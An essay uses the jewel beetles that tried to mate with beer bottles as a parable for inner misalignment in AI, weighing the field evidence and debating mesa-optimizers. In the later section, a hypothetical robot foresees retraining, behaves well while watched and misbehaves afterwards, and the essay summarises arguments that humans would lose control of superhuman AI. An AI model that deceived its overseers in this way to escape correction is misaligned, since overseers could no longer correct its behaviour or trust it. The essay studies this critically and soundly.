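# The jewel beetle and the beer bottle as a parable about misaligned AI

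## What the beetles did, and what later tellings added

The jewel beetle and the beer bottle is a well-known case of mistaken mating in animals. In September 1981, two entomologists, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, found male beetles trying to mate with empty brown beer bottles on a roadside in Western Australia. Males of this species find females at least partly by sight, which had presumably worked for as long as the species had existed. It failed, at least along that road, once people in passing cars began throwing out bottles that looked enough like females.

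The case bears on AI because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing their behavior line by line. Training repeatedly adjusts a system and keeps the changes that score well, roughly as natural selection does. Either process can produce a response to a proxy, a feature that usually, but not always, goes with whatever selection or training was rewarding. For the male beetle, the proxy was something like a shiny brown surface, which normally meant a female. Popular accounts often call the bottle a supernormal stimulus, an object that draws a stronger response than the natural one for which the response evolved. The corresponding worry about AI is inner misalignment, in which a trained system pursues a goal that differs from the objective its developers trained it on. Writers on AI usually argue this from humans and other animals and seldom mention the beetle, though it is easier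 to picture.

The strength of the comparison depends partly on what the beetles did, and people have added a lot to the story since 1983.

### Two days near Dongara

Gwynne and Rentz were looking for insects near Dongara, a coastal town about 350 km north of Perth, on 12 and 13 September. Their two-page account, *Beetles on the Bottle*, appeared in the *Journal of the Australian Entomological Society* in 1983. Male beetles were flying one to two meters above the ground in search of females, which are larger and cannot fly. A squat 370 ml beer bottle, which Australians call a "stubbie", lay on the ground. A male was gripping its bottom end and would not fall off when the two men shook the bottle.

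Retellings differ even on this opening scene, though the difference matters little. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* is Robert Krulwich's 2013 retelling for American public radio, and it quotes the paper several times. He describes one beetle on the first bottle and three more bottles nearby, two with a male on top. In Australian Geographic's *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*, two males land on the first bottle and the entomologists later find two more males.

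Gwynne and Rentz then set four stubbies on open ground where passing males could see them. Within 30 minutes, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. In total, six males mounted the stubbies, and all stayed until the observers removed them. One male kept trying to mate while ants bit the soft parts of his everted genitalia. A wine bottle in a different shade of brown attracted no beetles.

Douglas had already published a photograph of the behavior in 1980. Gwynne and Rentz added an explanation and the small trial with the four bottles.

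Gwynne and Rentz attributed the males' mistake to color and reflected light. The female's wing cases, the hard shell over her back, are golden brown and covered in small dimples. The short beer bottles of the time, called stubbies, were a similar brown and had bands of small glass bumps near the base that reflected light much as the wing cases do. The males were not attracted by beer, since the bottles were long dry, as Krulwich relates, and the males did not gather at the open end.

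Gwynne and Rentz also tied the behavior to sexual selection theory, which deals with competition for mates. The theory's general reasoning is that a male insect often puts little into each mating and may gain offspring from every additional one, whereas a female puts a lot into her eggs. A male that passes over a real female therefore tends to lose more than one that wastes a few minutes on the wrong object. Selection should then favor males that are eager and not very choosy, and males should make most of the mating errors. On this account, the beetle's loose standard was not a defect as long as nearly every large, shiny brown thing on the sand was a female, because a stricter test would have lost the male matings and gained him very little.

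### What four bottles could not settle

Six males on four bottles are enough to show that the behavior was real and repeatable on that road, but not to isolate its cause. A stubbie differs from bare sand in color, gloss, texture, size and shape, and Gwynne and Rentz did not vary these one at a time. To do that, they would have needed smooth brown bottles, bumpy green ones and small brown ones, with enough of each to compare.

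The wine bottle is the closest thing to a control, but a weak one. There was only one, and two of the four stubbies had also attracted no beetles after half an hour, so the result could easily be due to chance. A wine bottle is also a different shape from a stubbie and usually has no bumps, so even if beetles did avoid wine bottles, that would not show that the shade of brown was the reason.

The word "supernormal" needs more support than it has. *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences* (Van Den Berg, 2021), a short *National Geographic* article, applies it to the bottle and describes the male as apparently mistaking the bottle for a giant female. The term may well be right, but it means that the bottle draws more response than a female does. Testing that would require offering males a bottle and a live female together, or measuring the response to each under the same conditions.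 The trial at Dongara did not offer males a choice between a bottle and a female. Their refusal to leave the bottles looks like evidence of a stronger attraction, but a male might also stay for hours without preferring the bottle, because it never supplies whatever ends mating with a female.

It seems safest to say that the bottle was enough to trigger mating attempts. Whether it was a supernormal stimulus, one that attracts males more strongly than a real female does, is an open question. The parable doesn't need that stronger claim, because a response to a proxy goes wrong whenever the wrong object can trigger it.

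### Which beetle it was

Gwynne and Rentz called their beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, the accepted name in 1983. Many retellings still use that name, but it is probably no longer the right one. In 1892 the cataloguer Kerremans listed another beetle, *J. saundersii*, as a synonym of *J. bakewellii* (taxonomists now write the name with a double i), and later authors followed him. That left one species spread over very different country from western Victoria to Western Australia. Bellamy and Weir (2008), in *The reinstatement of Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson 1879*, found no published reason for the merger and made *J. saundersii* a valid species again.

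The reinstated name applies to the Dongara beetles. In the paper's entry *Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1879*, Weir (2008) states that this western species is the one in the bottle papers. The companion entry, *Julodimorpha bakewellii White 1859*, assigns the older name to the beetle of eastern arid habitats. The western specimens that Bellamy and Weir list came from the Swan River and from Eneabba, a town near Dongara, but none came from Dongara itself, so the identification seems to rest on locality. Bellamy and Weir add that they cannot yet define where either species' range ends.

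Specialists have accepted the split, somewhat cautiously. In *Larvae of Australian Buprestidae (Coleoptera). Part 4. Genus Julodimorpha*, Bílý, Volkovitsh and Peterson (2013) count two valid species and "tentatively" assign their own larva to *J. saundersii*, following Bellamy and Weir. The Australian Faunal Directory, a national catalogue of animal species, records the reinstatement under *Species Julodimorpha saundersii Thomson, 1878* but still cites the 1983 bottle paper under *Species Julodimorpha bakewellii (White, 1859)*. In 2021, Van Den Berg still described the species designation as a matter of debate.

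Several later sightings from the same part of Western Australia were of *J. saundersii*. If the Dongara beetles were also *J. saundersii*, those sightings are further evidence about the same species.

### Orange peel, traffic cones and a brake light

In August 1981, a month before Gwynne and Rentz found their bottles, the entomologist Henry Howden photographed a male beetle trying to mate with a piece of orange peel near Yuna, also in Western Australia. Weir takes this to mean that other things with a similar texture and color also attract males. Orange peel is dimpled and slightly shiny, so it fits the 1983 explanation.

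Other objects fit less well. *Fluoro orange the new red light symbol for randy beetles* (Mitchell, 2016) reports that park rangers putting up road signs in Kalbarri National Park in 2015 saw dozens of males trying to copulate with fluorescent orange equipment, including traffic cones, safety vests and vehicle indicator lights. Anthony Desmond, a district manager in the state's parks department, suggested that the vests and indicators reflect light much as the female's wing cases do. The rangers planned a study for 2016 to find out what attracted the beetles. Hanlon's field note from Kalbarri, *the males didn’t seem to care…*, describes a male that landed on the red brake light of his car and others that mounted dead females on the road.

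These are anecdotes, but there are enough of them to count against the simple explanation that a male mates with anything brown, glossy and dimpled. A safety vest isn't brown, and its texture isn't much like a dimpled shell. Males seem to accept a wide range of warm colors and, at least sometimes, don't seem to need the texture. That also makes it harder to explain by shade alone why they ignored the wine bottle. If they accept fluorescent orange, it is odd that they would reject a slightly different brown. Perhaps brightness or gloss matters more than hue. Hanlon's dead females suggest that a male doesn't need his partner to move in response either, although a dead female may still have her scent.

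*Beetle gloss is a cue of conspecifics, but only in sunny conditions*, a field study of another Australian jewel beetle, gives some support to the idea that gloss attracted the beetles to the bottles. The researchers found that glossy surfaces attracted *T. bonvouloirii* from near and far when the sun was out, and 99% of the beetles they caught were male. They suggest that glossy reflections probably explain the attraction to beer bottles too, but they detected no effect of gloss on how often males tried to copulate. If the bottle beetles are similar, the feature that attracts a flying male may differ from the one that triggers mating after he lands, in which case "the proxy" would be at least two features.

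Males may also use smell to find females. The entomologist Allen Sundholm wrote to Bellamy and Weir that males flew to females that sat still in the foliage and released pheromones, chemical signals that many insects use to find mates. His remark predates the split into two species, and Bellamy and Weir do not say which of the two he had watched. If it holds for the western beetle, males ordinarily use both scent and sight, and a glass bottle provides only the visual cue. The males at Dongara mounted the bottles anyway, so color and shine can apparently be enough to attract a male, but they may not be his only means of finding a mate.

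### Near extinction and the redesigned bottle

In 2011 Gwynne and Rentz received the Ig Nobel Prize in biology, a comic award for research that makes people laugh and then think. By the middle of the decade, people retelling the story had added an ending in which the bottles nearly wiped out the beetle and the brewers saved it.

Krulwich wrote in 2013 that beer companies learned their bottles were having a discernible effect on the beetle population and replaced the bumps with smooth glass, after which the beetles lost all interest. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman went further in his widely watched 2015 TED talk, *Do We See Reality as It Is?* He said that males swarmed over the bottles and lost all interest in real females, that the species almost went extinct, and that "Australia had to change its bottles to save its beetles." Michael Shermer then repeated the claim of near extinction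 in a Scientific American column on Hoffman, and wrote that males mounted stubbies until they died of heat, starvation or ants.

Neither Krulwich nor Hoffman cites a count of beetles from before or after the change, or names a brewery. Mitchell, by contrast, reports that people thought the bottles affected the beetle's reproduction but did not threaten its survival, because vast areas of bush had no bottles in them. This view is also more plausible on general grounds. Litter of this kind lies along roads, and a population can usually withstand some males wasting time on bottles, since the remaining males can fertilize the females. Dozens of males turned up on the rangers' equipment in 2015, and Hanlon found the beetles flying "quite commonly" over the heath. Those later sightings cannot rule out an earlier crash, since a species that brewers had rescued might look just the same, but there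 is no sign that anyone documented a crash.

The bottles probably did change, but nobody has shown that the brewery changed them to help the beetles. In Mitchell's article, Desmond says that current stubbies are mostly darker and lack the small bumps around the base. He calls it a rumor that the Swan Brewery made the change to spare the male beetles frustration. The organizers of the Ig Nobel Prizes write in Improbable Research's *The beetles on the bottle (sex and beer action video)* that they do not know how much truth, if any, there is in a video's claim about whether and why the manufacturer altered the design. Breweries alter their bottles for many reasons, so even a change that helped the beetles may not have been made for their sake.

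If Van Den Berg is right that other observers have since documented the behavior on social media, the beetles did not lose interest in bottles altogether. Her article includes a photograph of four beetles on one brown bottle at Shark Bay, several hundred kilometers north of Dongara.

Some smaller additions are also worth taking out. Hoffman says the males forsake real females, but showing that would take a choice test, which Gwynne and Rentz did not run. Of the causes of death Shermer gives, the ants come from the field observations, but starvation is a strange addition because Sundholm doubted that the adults feed at all. "Swarm" is a strong word for six males, although the rangers at Kalbarri later saw many more.

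The core of the case still holds, because males did mount the bottles and staying there did them some harm. But anyone who cites the near extinction in an argument about AI, to suggest that a bad proxy can destroy whatever relies on it, is using the least supported part of the story.

### Hoffman's argument about perception

Hoffman told the story to argue that evolution does not favor seeing the world as it is, not to make a point about AI. In the talk, he says the male beetle seemed to perceive females accurately until the bottles showed that it had only a trick for finding them. He extends the argument beyond beetles with simulations from his laboratory, in which artificial organisms compete for resources. Those whose perceptions track only fitness, meaning what is useful to them, almost always drive out those that perceive the simulated world accurately. He compares perception to the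 icons on a computer desktop, which are useful because they hide the machinery underneath, and concludes that space, time and physical objects are such icons for us.

The beetle supports the modest part of this, that a perceptual shortcut can serve an animal well and still misfire, and the comparison with AI needs only that part. It gives little support to the rest, because saying that the male made a mistake assumes that a bottle was there and not a female, which is an ordinary claim about physical objects. The philosopher Manolo Martínez also challenges the simulations. In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, he offers a family of counterexamples in which pursuing usefulness pushes an organism's signals toward objective features of the world.

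## Why an evolved cue fails when something new appears

Natural selection favors behavior that works on the objects an animal actually meets. A male beetle that finds females leaves offspring, and his sons tend to inherit his way of finding them, whether or not it would work anywhere else. The jewel beetle's loose standard therefore worked well until there were bottles. Inspecting each object thoroughly would have taken time, during which another male might have reached the female first, and it would have required eyes and nerve tissue that the animal has to grow and feed. Mistakes he would make about objects that never turn up don't reduce his number of offspring, so selection doesn't remove them.

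The emerald ash borer, a green Asian jewel beetle that kills ash trees in North America, shows how an animal can limit how much it checks before acting. *Semiochemical and Communication Ecology of the Emerald Ash Borer, Agrilus planipennis* (Silk, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) reviews experiments in which researchers pinned dead beetles to leaves. Males hovering 30 cm to a meter above the leaves dropped straight onto the dead beetles' backs. They approached dead males as often as dead females, and beetles washed in solvent as often as unwashed ones. They discriminated only after landing, when they felt the beetle with their antennae and spent the most time on unwashed females, whose shells carry a particular hydrocarbon once they are sexually mature. When researchers put that compound back on washed females, the males' interest returned.

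So the male uses a rough visual test from a distance and a much better chemical test on contact. A wrong landing normally wastes a few seconds, which is presumably why the first test can stay so rough.

### Two rules that agree until the bottle arrives

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a male beetle scores each object in view by multiplying its gloss by its size, then flies to the one with the highest score. Rule A sets no upper limit on size, while under rule B he ignores any object with a size above 1.5.

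| Object | Gloss | Size | Score under rule A | Score under rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 1 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 | 0.8–1.2 |
| Stone | 0.1 | up to 3 | up to 0.3 | up to 0.15; larger stones ignored |
| Bottle | 1 | 4 | 4 | ignored |

While there are only females and stones, the smallest female scores 0.8 and the largest stone 0.3, so males with either rule always pick a female. They mate equally often, so selection favors neither rule. Which rule the species ends up with depends on chance or on which is easier to build. Rule A is slightly simpler because it needs no size limit, so it is, if anything, more likely.

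Then someone throws a bottle out of a car. A male following rule A gives it a score of 4, more than three times that of the largest female, and flies to it, while a male following rule B ignores it and finds a female as before. The bottle is off-distribution, meaning outside the range of situations in which selection shaped the rule. The first male's mistake is an example of proxy hijacking, in which something captures behavior because it has the proxy (here, gloss and size), even though it lacks what the proxy stood for. Watching these males on sand without bottles, however long, would not have revealed which rule they followed.

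Selection can also favor something like rule A directly. If larger females laid more eggs, males would benefit from preferring them. *Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* describes a similar case in cichlid fish that live in empty snail shells. When researchers offered the fish printed shells with features up to three standard deviations above the average, the fish most commonly preferred the most exaggerated ones. The paper suggests that preferences for supernormal stimuli may arise when the benefit of choosing a slightly exaggerated object outweighs the harm of choosing a far too exaggerated one. The fish seldom encounter shells that extreme in nature.

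### The price of a trap depends on how common it is

A male beetle can get stuck on a bottle even if he never compares it with a female. Suppose he mounts the next large, glossy object he finds, meets females and bottles at random, moves on after mating with a female, and never leaves a bottle. The last assumption is strong but plausible, since Gwynne told Williams (2011), in *Nature mimics*, that males keep trying to mate with a bottle until the sun or ants kill them.

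If a share *p* of the male's encounters are with females, his chance of getting at least one mating is *p*, his chance of at least two is *p*², and so on. Adding these chances together gives the expected number of matings before the first bottle:

*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = *p* / (1 − *p*)

The number of matings a male can expect before he meets a bottle equals the ratio of females to bottles. He can expect nine if there are nine females to every bottle, and one if the numbers are equal. But even at nine to one, a tenth of the males meet a bottle first and never mate.

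A male may not manage nine matings in his life anyway. Suppose he lives long enough for five, again an invented number. With 99 females to each bottle, he would average about 4.85 matings, and a male that ignored bottles would get only 3% more. With equal numbers of females and bottles, he would average just under one, and a male that ignored bottles would get about five times as many. Selection against the mistake therefore grows from weak to very strong as bottles become common.

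Rarity gives much less protection to a male following rule A, because he compares his options. If he can see nine females and one bottle at the same time, he flies to the bottle. So it matters in practice whether an animal merely accepts a lure or prefers it to the real thing, and we need an experiment to find out which.

### Red rods and plastic beetles

The best-known supernormal stimulus is a thin red rod with three white bands near its tip. Herring gull chicks peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to get food, and in 1950 the ethologists Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that newly hatched chicks pecked at the rod even more than at a model of a parent's head. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically, but *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (Ross-Smith, 2009) did so with a closely related gull.

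Ross-Smith hatched 31 chicks in an incubator, so that none had seen a parent, and showed them three objects one at a time in random order. In 30 seconds the chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod, 17.1 times at a flat card model of a gull's head in profile, and 16.2 times at a model of the head from below. They pecked about 27% more at the rod than at the profile, a clear but moderate difference. The card was probably a fair substitute for a parent, because in a separate experiment chicks' pecking rates at card models and real gull heads did not differ significantly.

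Showing a chick objects one at a time measures how strongly it responds to each, but doesn't make it choose between them. In another experiment, Ross-Smith gave ten chicks a piece of card with two parallel red arms, one plain and one with three white stripes. When the stripes were 3 mm wide, the chicks pecked the striped arm 16.3 times on average and the plain arm 1.4 times. The chicks preferred the striped arm, but because both options were artificial, the test doesn't show whether they would prefer the rod to a parent.

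The stripes are puzzling because adults of this species have none on their bills. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because it resembled a parent's bill as a crouching chick would see it from below. Ross-Smith found little support for this, since a model of the bill's underside did no better than one in profile. The chicks tended to choose food that was red, thin or striped, so the rod may draw on a built-in preference for things like worms. But Ross-Smith could not rule out that the response is a byproduct of how the chick's nervous system works, a "hidden" preference that no object in the species' past had triggered.

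The chicks pecked most at rods 3 to 4.5 mm thick and less at rods of 10 or 12 mm, so their preference for thickness is closer to rule B.

In *Detecting emerald ash borers (Agrilus planipennis) using branch traps*, Domingue, Pulsifer and colleagues (2014) compared artificial female ash borers with real ones. They hung three sticky traps on neighboring branches of each of 22 trees in Pennsylvania. One trap had no decoy, one had dead females pinned to it, and one had 3D-printed plastic beetles painted metallic green. Over the season the traps caught 8, 89 and 84 males respectively, so the plastic beetles attracted males about as well as the dead females did. A live female might have done better than either, since she can move and give off scent.

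A decoy can attract a male beetle without fooling him completely. In *Fine-scale features on bioreplicated decoys of the emerald ash borer* (2014), Domingue, Pulsifer and colleagues watched males of a related species, the two-spotted oak borer, in a Hungarian forest. They pinned real dead beetles and several kinds of decoy to leaves about 10 cm apart and rearranged them every ten minutes. Males flew toward all of them. Of the males that approached each type, 96% landed on the real beetles, 74% on replicas stamped from a mold of a real beetle, which had the fine pits and spines of its wing cases, and 7% on the smooth printed decoys. None tried to mate with any replica, whereas 27% of those approaching real beetles tried to mate with them.

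Smooth decoys caught many ash borers, even though oak borers almost never landed on them. The species differ, but the glue is probably part of the reason. It covered the upper surface of the trap as well as the decoy, so a male that veered off at the last moment could still get stuck. *Enhancing Buprestidae monitoring in Europe* reports that decoys did not increase catches on traps without glue. One explanation it offers is that a male could land on such a decoy and fly away again.

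### Harmful without being preferred

These results help separate supernormal stimuli from evolutionary traps, which people often conflate when they tell the bottle story. A stimulus is supernormal if it provokes a stronger response than the natural one does, whether or not it causes harm. An evolutionary trap occurs when a change in the environment makes a cue that once led to good choices lead to harmful ones. The red rod was supernormal, but pecking at it for half a minute did a chick no obvious harm. The plastic ash borer was no more attractive than a dead female, but it killed males because someone had put glue around it.

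A lure can kill even if it attracts less well than the real thing. Oak borers landed less often on the textured replicas than on dead beetles, and did not try to mate with them. But the replicas also conducted electricity, and *Bioreplicated visual features of nanofabricated buprestid beetle decoys* (Domingue, Lakhtakia and colleagues, 2014) describes traps in which electrified replicas stunned and killed the beetles that landed. The male's chemical check did not protect him because the harm came before he could complete it. His two-stage system relied on landing being safe, which it had been until people built the trap.

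Supernormal lures are also hard to identify in advance. The begging calls of a cuckoo chick are a standard candidate, since foster parents of other species work hard to feed it. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* tested this by playing cuckoo calls to barn swallows, an uncommon host. The researchers expected the parents to bring more food, but they did not, and the males brought less.

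Some lures do seem to be both harmful and preferred to the real thing. Australian tongue orchids imitate the scent and look of a female wasp, and male wasps pollinate them while trying to mate, sometimes wasting sperm. The biologist Anne Gaskett told Williams that males tend to ignore real females when orchids are around. Williams calls this an evolutionary trap too, though it fits the definition loosely, because the orchid evolved to exploit the wasp and no sudden change in the environment was needed. Most wasps seldom meet these orchids, and Williams says this is why they have not evolved resistance, which is consistent with the arithmetic for rare bottles.

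Honeybees in Australia fit the definition better. People brought them from Europe to a country where a crab spider sits on flowers and reflects ultraviolet light, which attracts insects. The honeybees fly to the spider's flower. Native pollinators also show some interest in these flowers but are less likely to land near the spider, plausibly because selection has had much longer to act on them.

### How cockroaches stopped eating the bait

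Researchers have traced a correction of this kind to nerve cells in the German cockroach, a case reviewed in *Changes in the Peripheral Chemosensory System Drive Adaptive Shifts in Food Preferences* (Wada-Katsumata, Robertson and colleagues, 2018). Poisoned baits became popular in the early 1980s. They typically mixed an insecticide with corn syrup, which contains the sugars glucose and fructose, and cockroaches ate it readily because sweetness had always been a good sign of food. Within a few years the baits worked much less well. In 1989 researchers collected a population in Florida that refused them. These cockroaches avoided the glucose and had no special tolerance of the poison.

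The averse cockroaches differ in their sense of taste. In an ordinary cockroach, glucose stimulates a nerve cell that responds to sweet things and leads the animal to eat. In the averse cockroaches, it also stimulates a cell that responds to bitter things, and the sweet cell responds much more weakly. A single major gene controls the difference, and one altered copy is enough to make a cockroach reject glucose at high concentrations. That made the correction unusually easy, because even a rare carrier with one copy had some protection. In one experiment, five days of glucose bait killed mostly non-averse cockroaches, which shifted a mixed population toward the averse type.

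The cockroaches evolved to use glucose as a new proxy for the poison. The averse cockroaches still cannot detect the poison itself, and they accept fructose. Manufacturers responded by changing their recipes, at considerable cost. Where there is no bait, averse cockroaches still reject good food that contains glucose. *Salivary Digestion Extends the Range of Sugar-Aversions in the German Cockroach* reports that saliva breaks complex sugars into simple ones, so the aversion probably extends to many foods that contain little glucose before they are eaten.

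Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017), in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes*, measured how much the aversion disadvantages cockroaches when there is no poison. They started 48 caged populations, each with ten adults of the averse type and ten of the ordinary type, and fed each population one of four diets. If the types had done equally well, about 25% of the cockroaches should have been purely of the ordinary type. After 12 months, their share was significantly higher on every diet. Where all the food contained added glucose, it was already higher after six months.

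The aversion also interfered with mating. A courting male offers the female a sugary secretion, and a glucose-averse female may find it bitter and end the courtship. *Exploring and Mitigating Insecticide Resistance in Urban Pests*, a review, reports that the sugar blend in the males' secretions has since changed and that this restores mating success.

For selection to change how the cockroaches responded to glucose, some of them already had to taste it differently. Jensen and colleagues think the gene variant may have existed at low frequency in many populations before anyone sold bait. The bait then had to kill great numbers of the rest over several years, in a species that breeds quickly. A cage of 20 cockroaches held about 2,150 on average a year later. No cockroach that had eaten a fatal dose benefited from the change. The jewel beetles near Dongara were probably under far weaker pressure,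 since most males may never have met a bottle. Even strong pressure would have achieved nothing unless some males already had a heritable tendency to avoid bottles.

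## What the beetle is taken to show about AI, and the objections

Selection can change a species over generations, but each animal keeps using the responses it inherited, even after they stop working. The warning about AI starts from this difference between the process that shapes a creature and the creature itself.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, described the gap in two blog posts. He took the title of one, *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007), from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Selection favors genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes through its offspring and other relatives. But the organism just carries out the adaptations it has, without working out what would raise its fitness. Human taste buds led people to sugar and fat when both were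 scarce, and they still do now that both are cheap. Yudkowsky writes that someone who aimed at fitness would never eat a cookie unless they were starving. Tooby and Cosmides, quoted in the LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, explain that selection "cannot directly 'see' an individual organism in a specific situation".

The other post, *Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), already uses terms from machine learning. A candy bar has more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the ancestral world. Yudkowsky writes that it has "hijacked" the old signal of healthy food, with a taste that "wasn't in the training dataset". Companies design candy bars and video games to attract people, whereas beer bottles attract beetles by accident. Each company gains by making its product slightly more tempting than its rivals', but has less reason to make food healthy,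 since people can't taste healthfulness.

### Goals that nobody specified

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced technical terms for this worry. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. Training is an optimizer because it searches through possible settings of a neural network. The network it finds may sometimes be an optimizer too, searching for ways to reach a goal rather than only carrying out learned responses. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer.

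Programmers choose the training objective, but they don't directly choose the goal of a mesa-optimizer. That goal is whatever happened to produce good scores during training. Inner misalignment is a mismatch between the two. (Whether the training objective captures what the programmers wanted is a separate problem, outer alignment.)

Their example is an agent trained to find its way through mazes, with a reward for reaching a door. All the doors in training are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, just as the two beetle rules led to the same matings until the bottle arrived. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the agent might navigate competently to the red objects.

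| | Jewel beetle | Human | Maze agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Natural selection | Natural selection | Training |
| What the process favored | Passing on genes | Passing on genes | Reaching a door |
| Proxy | Something like a shiny brown surface | Sweetness, sexual pleasure | Redness |
| Off-distribution case | Beer bottle | Candy bar, contraception | Blue doors, and red objects that aren't doors |

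Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give the argument its most alarming form in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they argue that if people build superhuman AI, they will by default lose control of it. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Robin Hanson (2025) paraphrases their evolutionary argument, which holds that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind reveals little about what it will want in other circumstances. For example, someone who knew only how humans evolved would have struggled to foresee our taste for ice cream and sucralose, or our use of contraception. Sucralose is perhaps the closest parallel to the beer bottle in the human diet, since it tastes sweet but provides almost no calories.

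In an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are picking up strange impulses a bit like a squirrel's, and that a superintelligence would probably inherit "a variety of messy and mistargeted goals" from this stage of development. On this view, people who train AI shape it as natural selection shapes animals, rather than designing each part as an engineer would.

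Hubinger and colleagues claimed much less for the comparison with evolution. They called it "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and said they did not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny. An existence proof shows that a process can select strongly for one thing and produce a mind that pursues another. It does not show how often that happens or how far apart the two will be, and most of the objections are about those two quantities.

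### A beetle does not plan

Scott Alexander (2022), in *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers*, explains the idea with an imaginary insect much like the jewel beetle. It mates with anything that has a red dot on it, including the Japanese flag. Alexander likens it to a program that sorts pictures of dogs and cats, because both carry out a fixed response without having a drive or making a plan. He says humans are different, because evolution gave him hunger and he worked out for himself that he could satisfy it by opening the fridge and eating some cheese.

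If the jewel beetle is like Alexander's insect, it shows how a classifier goes wrong, whereas the warning about AI concerns a planner with the wrong goal. We can describe a male on a bottle either way, as having a good goal but a mistaken belief ("this is a female"), or as having accurate beliefs but a misdirected goal ("I want shiny brown things").

The two descriptions lead to different predictions only if the male discovers that the bottle isn't a female. A male with a mistaken belief should then leave, and one with a misdirected goal should stay. The males at Dongara stayed even under attack by ants, but they may never have discovered their mistake, because nobody knows whether a male can tell a bottle from a female at all. He may also have neither beliefs nor goals. Male ash borers lose interest in a solvent-washed female after touching her, which looks like a belief being corrected,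 but two fixed responses, first to sight and then to chemistry, would look the same. Hoffman's reading, that the male has only a trick for finding females, fits all of these possibilities.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that behavior alone can't show whether something is an optimizer, because that depends on what goes on inside it. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle but doesn't search for ways to do so.

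For AI, the distinction matters because better information can correct a mistaken belief but not a misdirected goal. Alexander knows why evolution gave him a sex drive, but knowing this doesn't make him want to spread his genes. He imagines a robot that has learned on sunny days to throw strawberries into a gleaming metal bucket, and in the evening throws them at a streetlight. If the robot only has reflexes, its programmers can test it at night, notice the mistake and retrain it. If it is a clever planner that wants strawberries near lights, it may foresee the retraining, fill the bucket while people are watching and throw strawberries at streetlights afterwards.

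One answer to the objection is that the beetle is a mild case. A male beetle finds only the bottles that people discard, and he loses little on average as long as females greatly outnumber them. A planner that wanted shiny brown things could make its own bottles, much as humans already make candy bars and video games to satisfy their own desires. The rarity of bottles, which probably protected most of the beetles, would then no longer offer any protection.

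This answer works only if training produces planners. Hubinger and colleagues offer a simple model of when it would. Suppose training can apply *P* bits of optimization in total, where each bit halves the range of behaviors still under consideration, and the system will face *N* kinds of situation that each need different behavior. Training can spend *f*(*x*) bits on building a system able to do *x* bits of searching for itself, then divide what remains among the situations. The optimization that goes into each situation is

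(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

If *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = 20*x* (figures chosen only for easy arithmetic), training devoted entirely to ready-made responses supplies 100 bits per situation when there are ten situations, but only 10 bits when there are a hundred. Training devoted entirely to search gives *x* = 50 in both cases. Ready-made responses are therefore better when there are few situations, and search is better when there are many. A male beetle looking for a mate on bare sand presumably faces few situations, while a general-purpose assistant faces many.

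The model's inventors acknowledge that it leaves out a good deal. Training usually improves a system in small steps, so it might never produce a complete search procedure if a partial one is useless. In 2019 they were certain that no existing system was a dangerous mesa-optimizer, but they did not know whether future systems would be. Alexander knew of no full mesa-optimizer in 2022. Both judgments are old for such a fast-moving field.

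### Evolution or a lifetime of learning

People who give this warning usually rely on the example of humans, who, unlike the beetle, plan. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that this comparison fails too. His argument covers both the "sharp left turn", a feared moment when an AI's abilities leap ahead but its good behavior doesn't carry over, and inner misalignment.

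Pope points out that evolution doesn't train a mind directly. It builds a brain with certain reward signals, and the brain then learns for a lifetime. Assuming two updates a second over a 20-year generation, he calculates that the brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for every step of selection. When a person dies, what the brain learned is lost, except for whatever was passed on through culture. Pope therefore treats people in the ancestral world and people today as separate "training runs", rather than as one system that was trained on the savanna and later encountered candy bars. He thinks learning within one person's life is a closer comparison to AI training, and that the gap between human values and genetic fitness is just what evolution's two-level arrangement would produce.

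How much this matters depends on how much evolution specifies about a mind in advance. The researcher Steven Byrnes wrote, in answer to CuriousApe11's question *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. He placed Yudkowsky and Soares closer to Tooby, Cosmides and Steven Pinker, who think learning within a lifetime is less important.

Pope's objection applies less to the jewel beetle than to humans. A male's response to shiny brown surfaces is presumably inherited, not learned, so the same response passed from a world without bottles into a world with them. But the feared AI would plan, and the beetle probably doesn't. Humans do, but they learn many of their wants afresh, so neither animal resembles that AI in both respects.

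Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, finds little reassurance in Pope's account. He argues that if a mind's goals depend on the details of its training, developers who keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods should still be worried. He also argues that we would have been reassured if humans had turned out to strive consciously for genetic fitness, so the opposite result must be some evidence for concern. Pope replied in the comments that it is no evidence if evolution would have had the same result whether or not AI training shares the problem.

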